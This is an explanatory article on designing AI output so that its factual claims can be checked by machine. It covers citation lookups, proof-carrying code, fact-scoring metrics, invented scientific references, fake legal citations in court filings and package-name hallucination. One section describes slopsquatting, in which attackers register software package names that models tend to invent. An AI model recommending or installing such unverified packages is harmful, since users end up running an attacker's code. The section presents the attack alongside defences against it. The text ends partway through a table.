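# Designing AI outputs so their factual claims can be checked mechanically

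## What a machine can check in a factual claim

An AI system's output is mechanically checkable when its factual claims include something a program can test: an identifier that can be looked up in a registry, a quotation that must appear in a named document, a number tied to a database record, or a proof that a proof checker can verify. Interest in such output arises because language models make false statements even when given the right document, and write them in the same tone as true ones. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on a summarization leaderboard run by the company Vectara.

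A claim is a single statement of fact that could be true or false by itself, and it is the unit to check. A mechanical check uses fixed code or a database lookup, needs no judgment, and gives the same verdict every time. A model judge is a language model that decides whether a source supports a claim. It is also automatic, but it can misread the text.

### Five questions about one sentence

Here is a sentence invented for the purpose, drug and trial included:

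> Veltarin cut migraine days by 2.3 a month against placebo, and the benefit "was sustained through week 24" (PMID 99999999).

A PMID is a record number in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers. The sentence can be wrong in five ways.

| | Question about the sentence | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Does PubMed hold a record with this number? | A database lookup |
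| Fidelity | Do the quoted words, and the digits 2.3, occur in that paper? | String comparison, given the paper's text |
| Binding | Is 2.3 the monthly fall in migraine days, for this drug, relative to placebo? | Code, if the number comes from a labelled record; otherwise a model judge or a person |
| Support | Would the cited passage, if true, establish the whole sentence? | A model judge or a person |
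| Source accuracy | Did the trial get the right answer? | No comparison of the sentence with the paper |

Existence and fidelity are easy to test, but passing either test proves little else about the claim. A wrong PMID can still belong to a real paper on another subject. A quotation check needs the paper's text, which may be behind a paywall, and someone has to decide beforehand whether a changed hyphen or a rounded decimal counts as a match. Searching for the digits 2.3 is a weak test because a paper about migraine could easily contain them several times, for example as the fall in the placebo group or as a standard deviation.

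In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) measured how common this last problem, binding, is in research papers written by AI agents. They had all the agents' result files, so they could trace each printed number to its origin. They labelled 211 numerical claims from 17 papers by hand and found 53 without proper support. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, metric or run. One paper reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57 that appeared in the files only as a timing of 1.57 seconds. A program that only looked for the digits somewhere in the files accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

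Code can do better than that if it also examines the labels. The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built finds every entry that rounds to the printed number, then scores how many words the entry's label and file path share with the text around the claim. It repeats the scoring with up to ten nearby false values. It certifies the claim only if the overlap exceeds a fixed threshold and the true value scores higher than every false one. Human annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. The researchers also gave a model judge, Claude Opus 5.5, the same text and the three best-matching entries. The model recognized 95% of the properly sourced claims, compared with 49% for the checker, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. These are small numbers from a single benchmark, but the trade-off is to be expected, since a model that reads more flexibly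 is also more likely to accept a number from the wrong place.

Support is harder still to check, because it depends on meaning. In the invented sentence, suppose the paper's words "was sustained through week 24" refer to an improvement in sleep. The sentence is then wrong even though its quotation is exact. A passage can also support a claim it doesn't state. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a passage containing George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, from which it follows that he was 25 at the release. The paper defines support by a test that people apply. A passage *P* supports a statement *s* if an ordinary hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*". The hearer must first fill in whatever the statement leaves to context, since "he was 25 years old" cannot be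 tested until someone works out who "he" is and what time the statement refers to.

Model judges now do much of this checking, with middling results. The standard test, LLM-AggreFact, pairs 29,320 claims with source documents and human verdicts. It scores systems by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject, so guessing earns 50%. Hobbs and Hinson tested their own company's product in November 2026, and it scored 79.5%, level with the best published system. Two commercial models used as components of the product each accepted about 89% of supported claims and rejected about 67% of unsupported ones when used alone. On ExpertQA, one of the test's eleven datasets, all the leading systems scored around 60%.

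Careful human writers also make claims that their sources don't support, mostly by overstating. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), the author required every quantitative claim in a set of evaluation criteria to be backed by a verbatim quotation from its source before publication. Five of the fifteen claims in the first draft failed. The source contradicted one, and the other four overstated the evidence. Fifteen claims is a very small sample, but the author had read the papers and was under no deadline.

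Checking that a sentence matches the paper does not show that the trial was right. The investigators may have miscounted, or later trials may have found no effect, so a sentence can report the paper accurately and still mislead. A lookup can show that a journal has retracted the paper, but most wrong papers have not been retracted. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality out of their definition and assign it to separate methods.

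### Making the writer supply the evidence

The idea of output that arrives with its own evidence comes from computer security. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee at Carnegie Mellon University wanted an operating system to run untrusted programs inside its kernel, where one bad memory access can do serious damage. Necula describes the procedure in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). The receiving system publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which memory addresses a program may read. The program's supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the policy. The receiving system then derives a logical formula from the program's instructions which, if provable, guarantees safety. A proof checker confirms that the attached proof proves that formula, and the program runs without further checks.

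The receiving system doesn't have to trust the stranger who sent the program or the tool that found the proof. It relies on its own policy and on a checker whose core fits in a couple of pages of code. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. Checking a proof is quick, even though finding one can take long computation or human help. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) measured checking times of 1 to 3 milliseconds for small filters that sort network traffic, and each program needs to be checked only once.

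A language model fits the stranger's role well. It can write the PMID, the exact words and their location, and a small program can then fetch the paper and compare the words with the text. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) applies the scheme to statistics from a database, and machine-checked proofs in mathematics are closest to the original scheme. Such a system should be fail-closed, meaning that it treats any claim that has not passed the check as unverified.

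In Necula's design, the kernel derives the formula from the program itself, so a cheat cannot substitute a valid proof about some other program. This does not carry over to ordinary prose. No fixed procedure derives, from an English sentence, exactly what its evidence would have to show, so binding and support remain unsettled even after existence and fidelity have passed. Even very formal work has this gap. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) attaches certificates written in the proof language Lean to the processing steps around a language model. The certificates hold only on listed assumptions, including that a model split the answer into claims correctly and that a model judged correctly which passages support or refute each one. Koomullil also concedes that the certificates cannot catch an error that the model repeats consistently and that matches a corrupted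 source.

### Checking after the fact

The alternative leaves the writer alone and inspects the finished text. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave this approach its usual form. A model breaks a text into atomic facts, short sentences with one piece of information each. A second step retrieves passages from a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, and a model decides whether they support each fact. The score is the supported share,

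$$f(y)=\frac{\text{number of atomic facts in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{number of atomic facts in } y},$$

averaged over the prompts that the model did not decline to answer. By human labelling, ChatGPT's biographies of people scored 58% in 2023.

This works on any text, even if its author had no interest in being checked, but it can fail in more places. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) points out that the step that splits the text can add statements the author never made or drop ones the author did make. Either mistake changes the score even though the text is the same. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) limit these errors by telling the splitting model to copy claims word for word. A small classifier, trained to recognize when one text implies or contradicts another, then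 compares each claim with up to 31 chunks of the source, ranging from the whole document to a sixteenth of it. The claim's score is its highest support score minus its highest contradiction score. A fixed classifier like this may return the same score every time, but it is still a model judge because it learned its verdicts from examples.

When to check a claim and what does the checking are separate choices. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran a mechanical check after the fact. The agents had not recorded which entry each number came from, so the checker had to guess from shared words. In one part of the sample it missed 37 properly sourced claims, and in 18 of those cases another entry matched the wording better. Writing the entry's name beside each number would have removed the guesswork and made the claims verifiable by construction, meaning that the writer supplies what the checker needs.

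Few systems quote their sources. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on models that link their text to evidence. Three quarters of the papers aim for citation, a marker that points to a source, 62% use the broader term attribution, and only 13% aim for quotation. Many papers fall under more than one heading. Among the approaches that draw on outside sources, 58% retrieve documents before the model writes, 20% rely on documents the user supplies, 18% look for sources after writing, and 4% retrieve during writing. Most of these systems therefore have the source at hand when they write and could point to an exact passage. Yet the systems cite whole documents in 43% of the studies, paragraphs in 40%, and single sentences in only 12%. If a system cites only a document, a program can confirm that the document exists but has no quoted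 words to compare with it.

### Why accuracy needs coverage beside it

Coverage is the share of an output's claims that include something a checker can test. Suppose two answers to the same medical question make 20 claims each. Answer A attaches evidence to 4 of them, and all 4 pass. Answer B attaches evidence to 16, and 15 pass. A has the higher pass rate, 100% to 94%, but its coverage is 20%, compared with 80% for B. A leaves the reader with 16 claims that have no evidence, while B leaves 4. A third answer could score 100% on both measures by making only 4 trivial claims that all pass, so the number of claims and their content matter too.

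Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, showed that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive statements easily score above 80% on metrics like FActScore while conveying almost nothing. Repeating the statement that Joe Biden is a human ten times gets a perfect score. Their remedy drops repeated claims and gives more weight to surprising ones. Min and colleagues, who created FActScore, had acknowledged that a model may score higher if it often declines to answer or writes fewer facts. Later measures also counted the number of supported facts. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) traces this change to SAFE, which sets the number of supported facts, *K*, that a response needs for full recall. The combined score, F1@*K*, is the harmonic mean of precision and that recall, and it can change how models rank. *HalluLens* (2025) cites results in which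 Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of 73.5, well below GPT-4 Turbo's 95.0.

When a checker has low coverage, a missing mark is also weak evidence that a claim is false. The checker of Alfaqeeh and colleagues certified about 23% of all real claims. In their held-out sample, roughly 69% of all claims were properly sourced. Among the claims the checker did not certify, 57% were properly sourced, so a reader who took "not verified" to mean "false" would have been wrong about most of them.

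## Scientific references and software packages: does the named thing exist?

Scientific references are among the easiest claims to test for existence, because each has separate fields for title, authors, year and identifier, and public catalogues list most papers that anyone would cite. Court decisions are harder to check. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that lookups failed to resolve legal citations nearly a hundred times as often as academic ones.

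### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN (which hosts working papers in social science and law). They checked only the titles of the references, in four steps.

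1. A program searched for each title in a combined index of two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found 95.1% of them, which left 4.9% unmatched.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the leftovers and removed entries that did not look like academic references. That cut the unmatched share to 2.33%.
3. The researchers extracted the remaining titles again, because the first pass had garbled some, and repeated the search. The unmatched share fell to 1.54%.
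4. They looked up the rest on Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if Scholar returned a clear match, or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

A reference that fails all four steps may still be real. Papers contained unmatched references long before language models, because authors make typing errors and cite works that no catalogue lists. The unmatched rate stayed roughly flat until late 2022, then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier rate as ordinary error and count only the excess as invented. This method estimates the number of invented references across the literature but cannot determine whether a particular reference is invented.

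By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend held to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

Subtracting a baseline cancels any error that stays the same from year to year, including GPT-4o-mini's mistakes in the second step, but not a change in what authors cite. If papers in 2025 cited more blog posts or very new preprints than papers in 2021 did, some of the excess would be real works that the catalogues missed. The method can also undercount, because a title search accepts a real title listed with invented authors. The link to language models is indirect but plausible. Fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing also have higher rates, with a correlation of 0.44.

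Invented references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A reviewer would usually be looking for one or two bad entries in a list of forty.

Existing safeguards stop few non-existent references. Among manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, the rate of these references was 2.2%, about 4.5 times the rate among accepted ones. But moderators don't audit reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references got through moderation. They also checked the later journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

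### What an identifier adds to a title

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, looked up references by their identifiers. Of 125.6 million references in open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, 97.1 million had a PubMed number. For each of these, a program fetched the record for that number from PubMed and from Crossref, a registry of DOIs (permanent identifiers for papers), and compared it with the details in the citing paper.

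Where the two disagreed, Claude 3.5 Haiku removed cases that looked like formatting differences, and the program searched for the remaining titles in four databases. A reference counted as fabricated if no database had its title, and as a reference error if the title existed but belonged to a different number. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and put the share of correct flags at 91%. Nobody measured how many fabrications the program missed.

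An identifier is useful because it leads to one record, which every field of the reference must match. Checking only that the identifier leads to a record is a much weaker test.

| Fault in the reference | Title search | Test that the identifier resolves | Comparison of its record with every field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented title, no identifier | Fails | Nothing to test | Nothing to test |
| Invented title, identifier of an unrelated paper | Fails | Passes | Fails |
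| Real title, identifier of an unrelated paper | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Real title and identifier, invented authors | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Correct reference to a paper that does not support the sentence | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The cases in the rows with real titles are common in practice. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) searched by hand for 464 suspect references from computing education papers and confirmed 30 as invented. Seventeen of these combined a real title with at least some false authors, and a title search would have passed all 17. Naddaf and Quill describe a borderline case in *Nature*. Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, of a citation to his work that he did not recognize. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and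 the DOI did not lead to the preprint. A title search that tolerates small differences might have accepted the reference.

The drawback is that the Lancet audit skipped the 23% of references that had no PubMed number, and an invented reference may well have none. For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as the Lancet audit found in three years. The figures are not directly comparable, because the two studies sampled different papers and the estimate by Zhao and colleagues is an excess over a baseline, which may include references that were not invented. Still, a gap that large suggests that the Lancet audit undercounts. The audit is more reliable on whether a particular reference is invented, and the estimate by Zhao and colleagues is the better guide to how many there are.

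A lookup can also fail because the network is down, so a failure alone doesn't show that a DOI is absent. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (2026), an audit of five models answering orthodontic questions, recorded a DOI as absent only if both Crossref and the central DOI resolver returned a definite "not found". It classified failed requests separately.

### Five checking tools, and what a flag is worth

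Several free programs now check a paper's whole reference list. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five of them on 104 references they had checked by hand, of which 71 were sound and 33 were faulty.

| Tool | Faulty references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
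| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than faulty ones, so its flags didn't help identify faulty references in this test set. RefChecker looks best for catching every faulty reference. But nearly a third of the references in the test set were faulty, a much higher share than in ordinary reference lists.

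Take 10,000 references and the arXiv rate of 0.39%. About 39 are invented and 9,961 are real. If RefChecker performs as it did in the test, it flags 32/33 of the invented ones, which is about 38, and 36/71 of the real ones, which is about 5,050. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. At forty references per paper, an editor would face about twenty false flags on every manuscript. In general, with *r* the share of references that are invented, *s* the share of invented ones that the tool flags and *f* the share of real ones that it flags,

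$$\text{share of flags that are correct}=\frac{r\,s}{r\,s+(1-r)\,f}.$$

With *r* at 0.39%, *f* would have to fall to about 0.4% for half the flags to be correct, even with a perfect catch rate.

The test set probably overstates *f* for ordinary bibliographies. All 71 sound references came from three documents, so one PDF with an awkward layout could account for many of the false flags. One of the three held 26 of the 33 faulty references, so it was unusual. The tools also flag small mismatches in venue or author names. Because the 33 faulty references include wrong metadata as well as invented works, the 97% doesn't measure how often the tools catch inventions.

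The audit by Zhao and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often title searches fail on ordinary reference lists. Its first search failed on 4.9% of references, and the second, after cleaning, on 1.54%. The table below counts all of these failures as false flags, which overstates the false-flag rate because some of them were invented references. It uses RefChecker's catch rate throughout.

| Share of real references flagged | Origin of the figure | Correct flags per 10,000 | False flags per 10,000 | Share of flags that are correct |
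|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | RefChecker on the test set | 38 | 5,050 | 0.7% |
| 4.9% | First title search | 38 | 488 | 7% |
| 1.54% | Search after cleaning | 38 | 153 | 20% |

A rate of one correct flag in five is tolerable if a person spends a minute on each flag, but much too low for an automatic penalty.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) extracted 741,656 references from papers at three conferences on language processing. They kept only references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's own venues, then flagged any whose title had no close match in the catalogues. They flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. Checking by hand, they found at least one invented reference in 295 of those papers, or one in ten.

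Counting flags per paper helps a good deal in telling invented references from parsing errors. An invented reference appeared in 5% of papers with one flag, 61% of those with four, and all ten of those with nine or more. Parsing errors seldom recur in the same reference list, whereas an author who pastes in one invented reference may paste in several. But two thirds of the papers with invented references had only one or two flags.

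Many false flags arise when tools extract references from a PDF, because they have to find the reference list, split it into entries and guess which words are the title. An AI system can remove this guesswork by writing each reference as a structured record, with the DOI in its own field. Errors in the catalogue can still cause false flags. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the records of the ACM, a large computing society and publisher. In 229 cases, the printed reference was correct and the ACM's data was wrong. One ACM entry, for example, had split the surname Chesñevar into "Ches nevar".

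### Penalties at ACL and arXiv

Conferences and preprint servers began to act on such checks in 2026. Badalova and Mayr report that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, checked the final versions of its accepted papers and found citations to non-existent literature in more than 100. Its organizers issued a statement on desk rejection (rejection without peer review) for papers with hallucinated references. Denny and colleagues write that arXiv has proposed lengthy bans for authors who submit fabricated references, and the news site The Decoder reports that the first sanctions are already in place. Some computing education venues also list fabricated references as grounds for desk rejection, and under the ACM's policy such references may lead to retraction.

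Sakai and colleagues argue against immediate penalties for invented references, because an author can pick one up from Google Scholar or a reference manager without having used a language model. They would rather give authors a tool to run before submission. That would also ease the base-rate problem, because an author can dismiss a false flag on a familiar paper in seconds, while a reviewer has to search for the paper. Their argument is weaker when the reference matches no real work, since whoever cited it cannot have read it. In either case, someone needs to confirm the flag by hand before anyone is banned.

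### How often current models still invent references

The evidence conflicts on how often models invent references. A Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models change over time found that the newest models hardly ever do, according to Vladimir Gubailovsky in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*. Turner (2026) wrote in *Agent Skill* in December that models fabricate references much less than they used to.

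Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers. They asked models without web search to supply the missing reference and its PubMed number or DOI. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of responses named a paper that no database contained. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026.

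Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented answers, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. It invented 21.3% of the answers it did give. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented 13.0%. A comparison that ignored refusals would rank Opus 4.8 above Sonnet 4.5, which is the wrong order for anyone who needs an answer.

Even when the models named a real paper, they often got its details wrong. Of the responses that named a real paper with a working identifier, only about half listed the authors correctly. The models usually got the first author right and made up the others. GPT-5.5 gave a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of responses but got every field right in only 48.1%. Other responses paired a real title with the wrong identifier. For example, one model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

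This test pushes models to invent references more than most uses do. The prompt demanded a complete reference, and in 50 of the 69 passages the published reference was itself fabricated, so there may have been no paper that fitted the gap well. The newest model tested dates from May 2026. The results are therefore consistent with reports that the latest models rarely invent references in normal use, but they show that several models from the past year still invented them when they had to answer from memory.

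Smaller models fabricate references more often, and a newer version is not always better. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten mostly small models for references without retrieval. The share of fabricated references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 48.8% for its predecessor, Haiku 3.5. These figures are somewhat too high, because 8 of 75 references that the checking program had rejected turned out to be real. When at least three of the models named the same work, it existed 95.6% of the time, so agreement between models can serve as a simple filter.

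Web search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that search-equipped systems cited. They counted an address as invented if it did not load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had never stored a copy. Between 3% and 13% of addresses met that definition, depending on the system. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its deep research mode, which writes long reports from many searches, had the highest rate at 13.3%, while OpenAI's comparable product had 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suggest the difference may depend on whether a system cites only pages it has opened, but they could not inspect either system.

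Three models then corrected their answers using a small program that tests links. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the same program but kept proposing addresses it had already flagged. For the three larger models, between 10% and 20% of links stayed undecided, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors.

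A stricter design allows a model to cite only from a list of known sources. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a system for drafting scientific manuscripts, put models under pressure to cite more than the supplied sources covered. When citations were not restricted to those sources, GPT-5.2 invented 34 of its 135 distinct citations. Seven of the 34 used arXiv numbers that did not exist. The other 27 attached false authors or dates to real arXiv numbers, so checking only that the number exists would not have caught them. When the system restricted citations to the supplied sources, two models produced 168 citations and invented none. With a sample of that size, the true rate of invented citations could still be about 2%.

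Neither design can detect when a writer cites the wrong paper. Turner built a checker that looks up every field and then has a model read the cited text. In Turner's own draft, it found a reference that was correct in every field but pointed to the wrong article. The passage called for Vicens and Bourne's 2007 article on collaboration, but the draft cited their 2009 article on teaching and research.

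### Package names that anyone can register

An existence check is only as reliable as the registry it uses, and a registry may list something only because people have written about it. Aaron Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that Google Scholar creates an entry for a cited work even when it cannot find the work itself. An invented title that several papers repeat can therefore look real. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries, and the last step of their own audit accepts a title that several papers have cited.

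In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, someone deliberately registers a software package under a name that a model invented. Programmers install packages, which are bundles of reusable code, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can upload a package under an unused name. If a model writes code that calls for a nonexistent package, the installation at first fails harmlessly. But an attacker can ask models similar questions to learn which names they tend to invent, register one, and fill the package with malicious code. The name then passes the existence check, and the next user who follows the model's advice installs the attacker's code.

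In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models name software packages that don't exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the package names against lists of registered packages. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. These figures are minimums, because an invented name counted as real if someone had already registered it.

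The attack works only if a model invents the same name repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each. In 43% of cases, the same name came back in all ten runs. The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates may not apply to current coding systems.

People and programs do install packages that models have invented. Bar Lanyado, then at the security company Lasso, noticed that models often recommended huggingface-cli, a package that did not exist on PyPI, and uploaded an empty package under that name. By March 2024 it had been downloaded more than 30,000 times in about three months. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security reported that an invented npm name, react-codeshift, had entered a set of instruction files for coding agents, which developers had copied into more than 200 repositories. Eriksen registered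 the name before an attacker could. Agents that follow such files may install a package without any person reading its name.

Of the single methods Spracklen and colleagues tested, fine-tuning models on valid package names reduced invented names the most, though the models then wrote worse code. But one invented name is enough for an attack if an attacker has registered it, so the installer needs to check more than whether a package exists. It can refuse packages that are less than a few weeks old, which gives security firms time to find malicious ones but does not stop an attacker who is willing to wait. Download counts are weaker evidence, because a name that models often invent collects downloads without any effort from the attacker.

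The strongest defence is a closed list, which also worked in *Paper Pilot*. A company can keep its own copy of the packages it has reviewed and block installation from anywhere else, so an attacker gains nothing by registering a name on PyPI or npm. Developers then have to wait for someone to review each new package. A lockfile, which records a cryptographic fingerprint of every package in a project, protects against later tampering but doesn't help if the package first installed was already the attacker's.

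## Court filings: does the cited case say what the filing says?

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022 over a serving cart that struck his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late, and his lawyers replied with a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. It led with *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) recounts that Steven Schwartz, who wrote the filing, had looked for the full decision and found nothing. His search was in effect an existence check done by hand, and its result was correct, but he cited the case anyway, supposing that it might be unpublished or hard to get. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

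### Volume, reporter, page

Publishers print US court decisions in numbered volumes called reporters. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) breaks the citation *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993) into its parts. The decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series. The cited passage is on page 767, and lawyers call this second page number a pincite. The parentheses contain the court and the year.

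Volume, reporter and first page together identify a decision. Reporter volumes have few gaps, so a made-up volume and page will usually fall inside a real decision. A lookup finds that decision only if the invented page happens to be its first page. The citations ChatGPT invented in the Mata case, which Castel traced one by one, include some that land on a first page and some that don't.

| Invented citation | What the reporter has there | Result of a lookup by first page |
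|---|---|---|
| *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | The middle of *J.D. v. Azar*, which starts at 1291 | Nothing |
| *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | The first page of *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* | *Gibbs* |
| *Hyatt v. N. Cent. Airlines*, 92 F.3d 1074 (11th Cir. 1996) | Two brief orders in other cases | The other orders |
| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | The middle of *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*, which starts at 1235 | Nothing |

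*Holliday* is the hardest to catch because only the name is wrong. *Order to Show Cause* (Castel, 2023) notes that *Gibbs* is also an Eleventh Circuit decision from 1984, so the court and year match. Searching for *Zicherman* by name finds a real Supreme Court case, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, but it is from 1996 and concerns a different question.

### More than 2,000 court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Vaquill, a company that sells US legal data, reports that the list had 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. Of the American decisions, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly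 the first nine months of 2026.

Charlotin told Scientific American, in *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, that the number of decisions had levelled off at 350 to 400 a quarter. It seems to have risen since. A copy of Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* from 17 May 2026 lists 1,455 decisions, 729 more than 146 days earlier. That is about 455 a quarter, though some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

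The list covers only what a court noticed and wrote about, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. Not every entry led to a punishment. In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, Langham (2026) counts 524 American instances for 2025, with monetary sanctions in 97 and referrals to disciplinary authorities in 59.

Invented cases are the most common fault, but according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), misrepresented precedents and false quotations are also frequent. Charlotin's entry for the Mata case lists ten fabricated cases, seven misrepresented ones and one false quotation.

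### What the lookup tools test

Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, runs CourtListener, a free database of court decisions. In 2024 Free Law Project launched a lookup service to catch invented citations. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes how it works:

1. A program called Eyecite scans up to 64,000 characters of text, about 50 pages, for anything shaped like a case citation.
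2. It standardizes the abbreviations, so that "576 US 644" becomes "576 U.S. 644". If no such reporter exists, as in "33 Umbrella 422", it returns an error.
3. It searches for the volume, reporter and page among 18.1 million citations. It returns the matching case, several possible cases, or "not found".

The service skips statutes, law journal articles and the short forms "id." and "supra", which lawyers use to cite a case again. It also doesn't check that the case name in the filing matches the case it finds. For *Holliday*, it would report success and return the record for *Gibbs*, so other code or a person would have to compare the names.

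That comparison also produces false flags. LawNext's *LawDroid launches CiteCheck AI, a fail-safe against AI citation hallucinations* (2025) describes its reviewer's test of a commercial checker built on CourtListener. The checker caught the invented citations, but it also rejected real cases because the brief had abbreviated their names, as in "U.S. Dep't of Justice". Real cases with only a Westlaw number got the same message as invented ones. Westlaw and Lexis, the two big subscription databases, assign their own numbers to decisions, and CourtListener often cannot match them.

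Liu and colleagues measured that gap by looking up 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, about 10%, and most of those were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. So Schwartz's excuse was not absurd in general, and a checker should report a citation it can't find as unverified rather than invented.

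Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (October 2026) describes the university's Mellea-LRC tool, which extracts the citations from a filing, checks whether each is authentic, and then tries to check whether it supports what the filing says. The tool relies on language models. Its developers write rules for the model's output as ordinary code, and the software reruns the model until the output meets them. These rules can enforce a verdict's format but not its correctness. The team tried the tool on 26 public filings with falsified citations, and it took about eight minutes per document. The announcement gives no accuracy figure.

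### Which errors a program catches

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy, but for other systems. They took 1,000 excerpts from the old appeal briefs, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 statements written by language models about what real cases held. They then gave several models access to CourtListener and web search and asked them to find the errors in a held-out part of this collection. The table shows the results for GPT-5 and for Claude Opus 4.8, which ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

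| Error | What can catch it | Caught by GPT-5 | Caught by Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Lookup | 100% | 94% |
| The name and the citation belong to different cases | Lookup, then a comparison of names | 100% | 84% |
| The quotation has altered words | String comparison with the opinion | 95% | 72% |
| The pincite is wrong | The opinion's text with page numbers | 53% | 4% |
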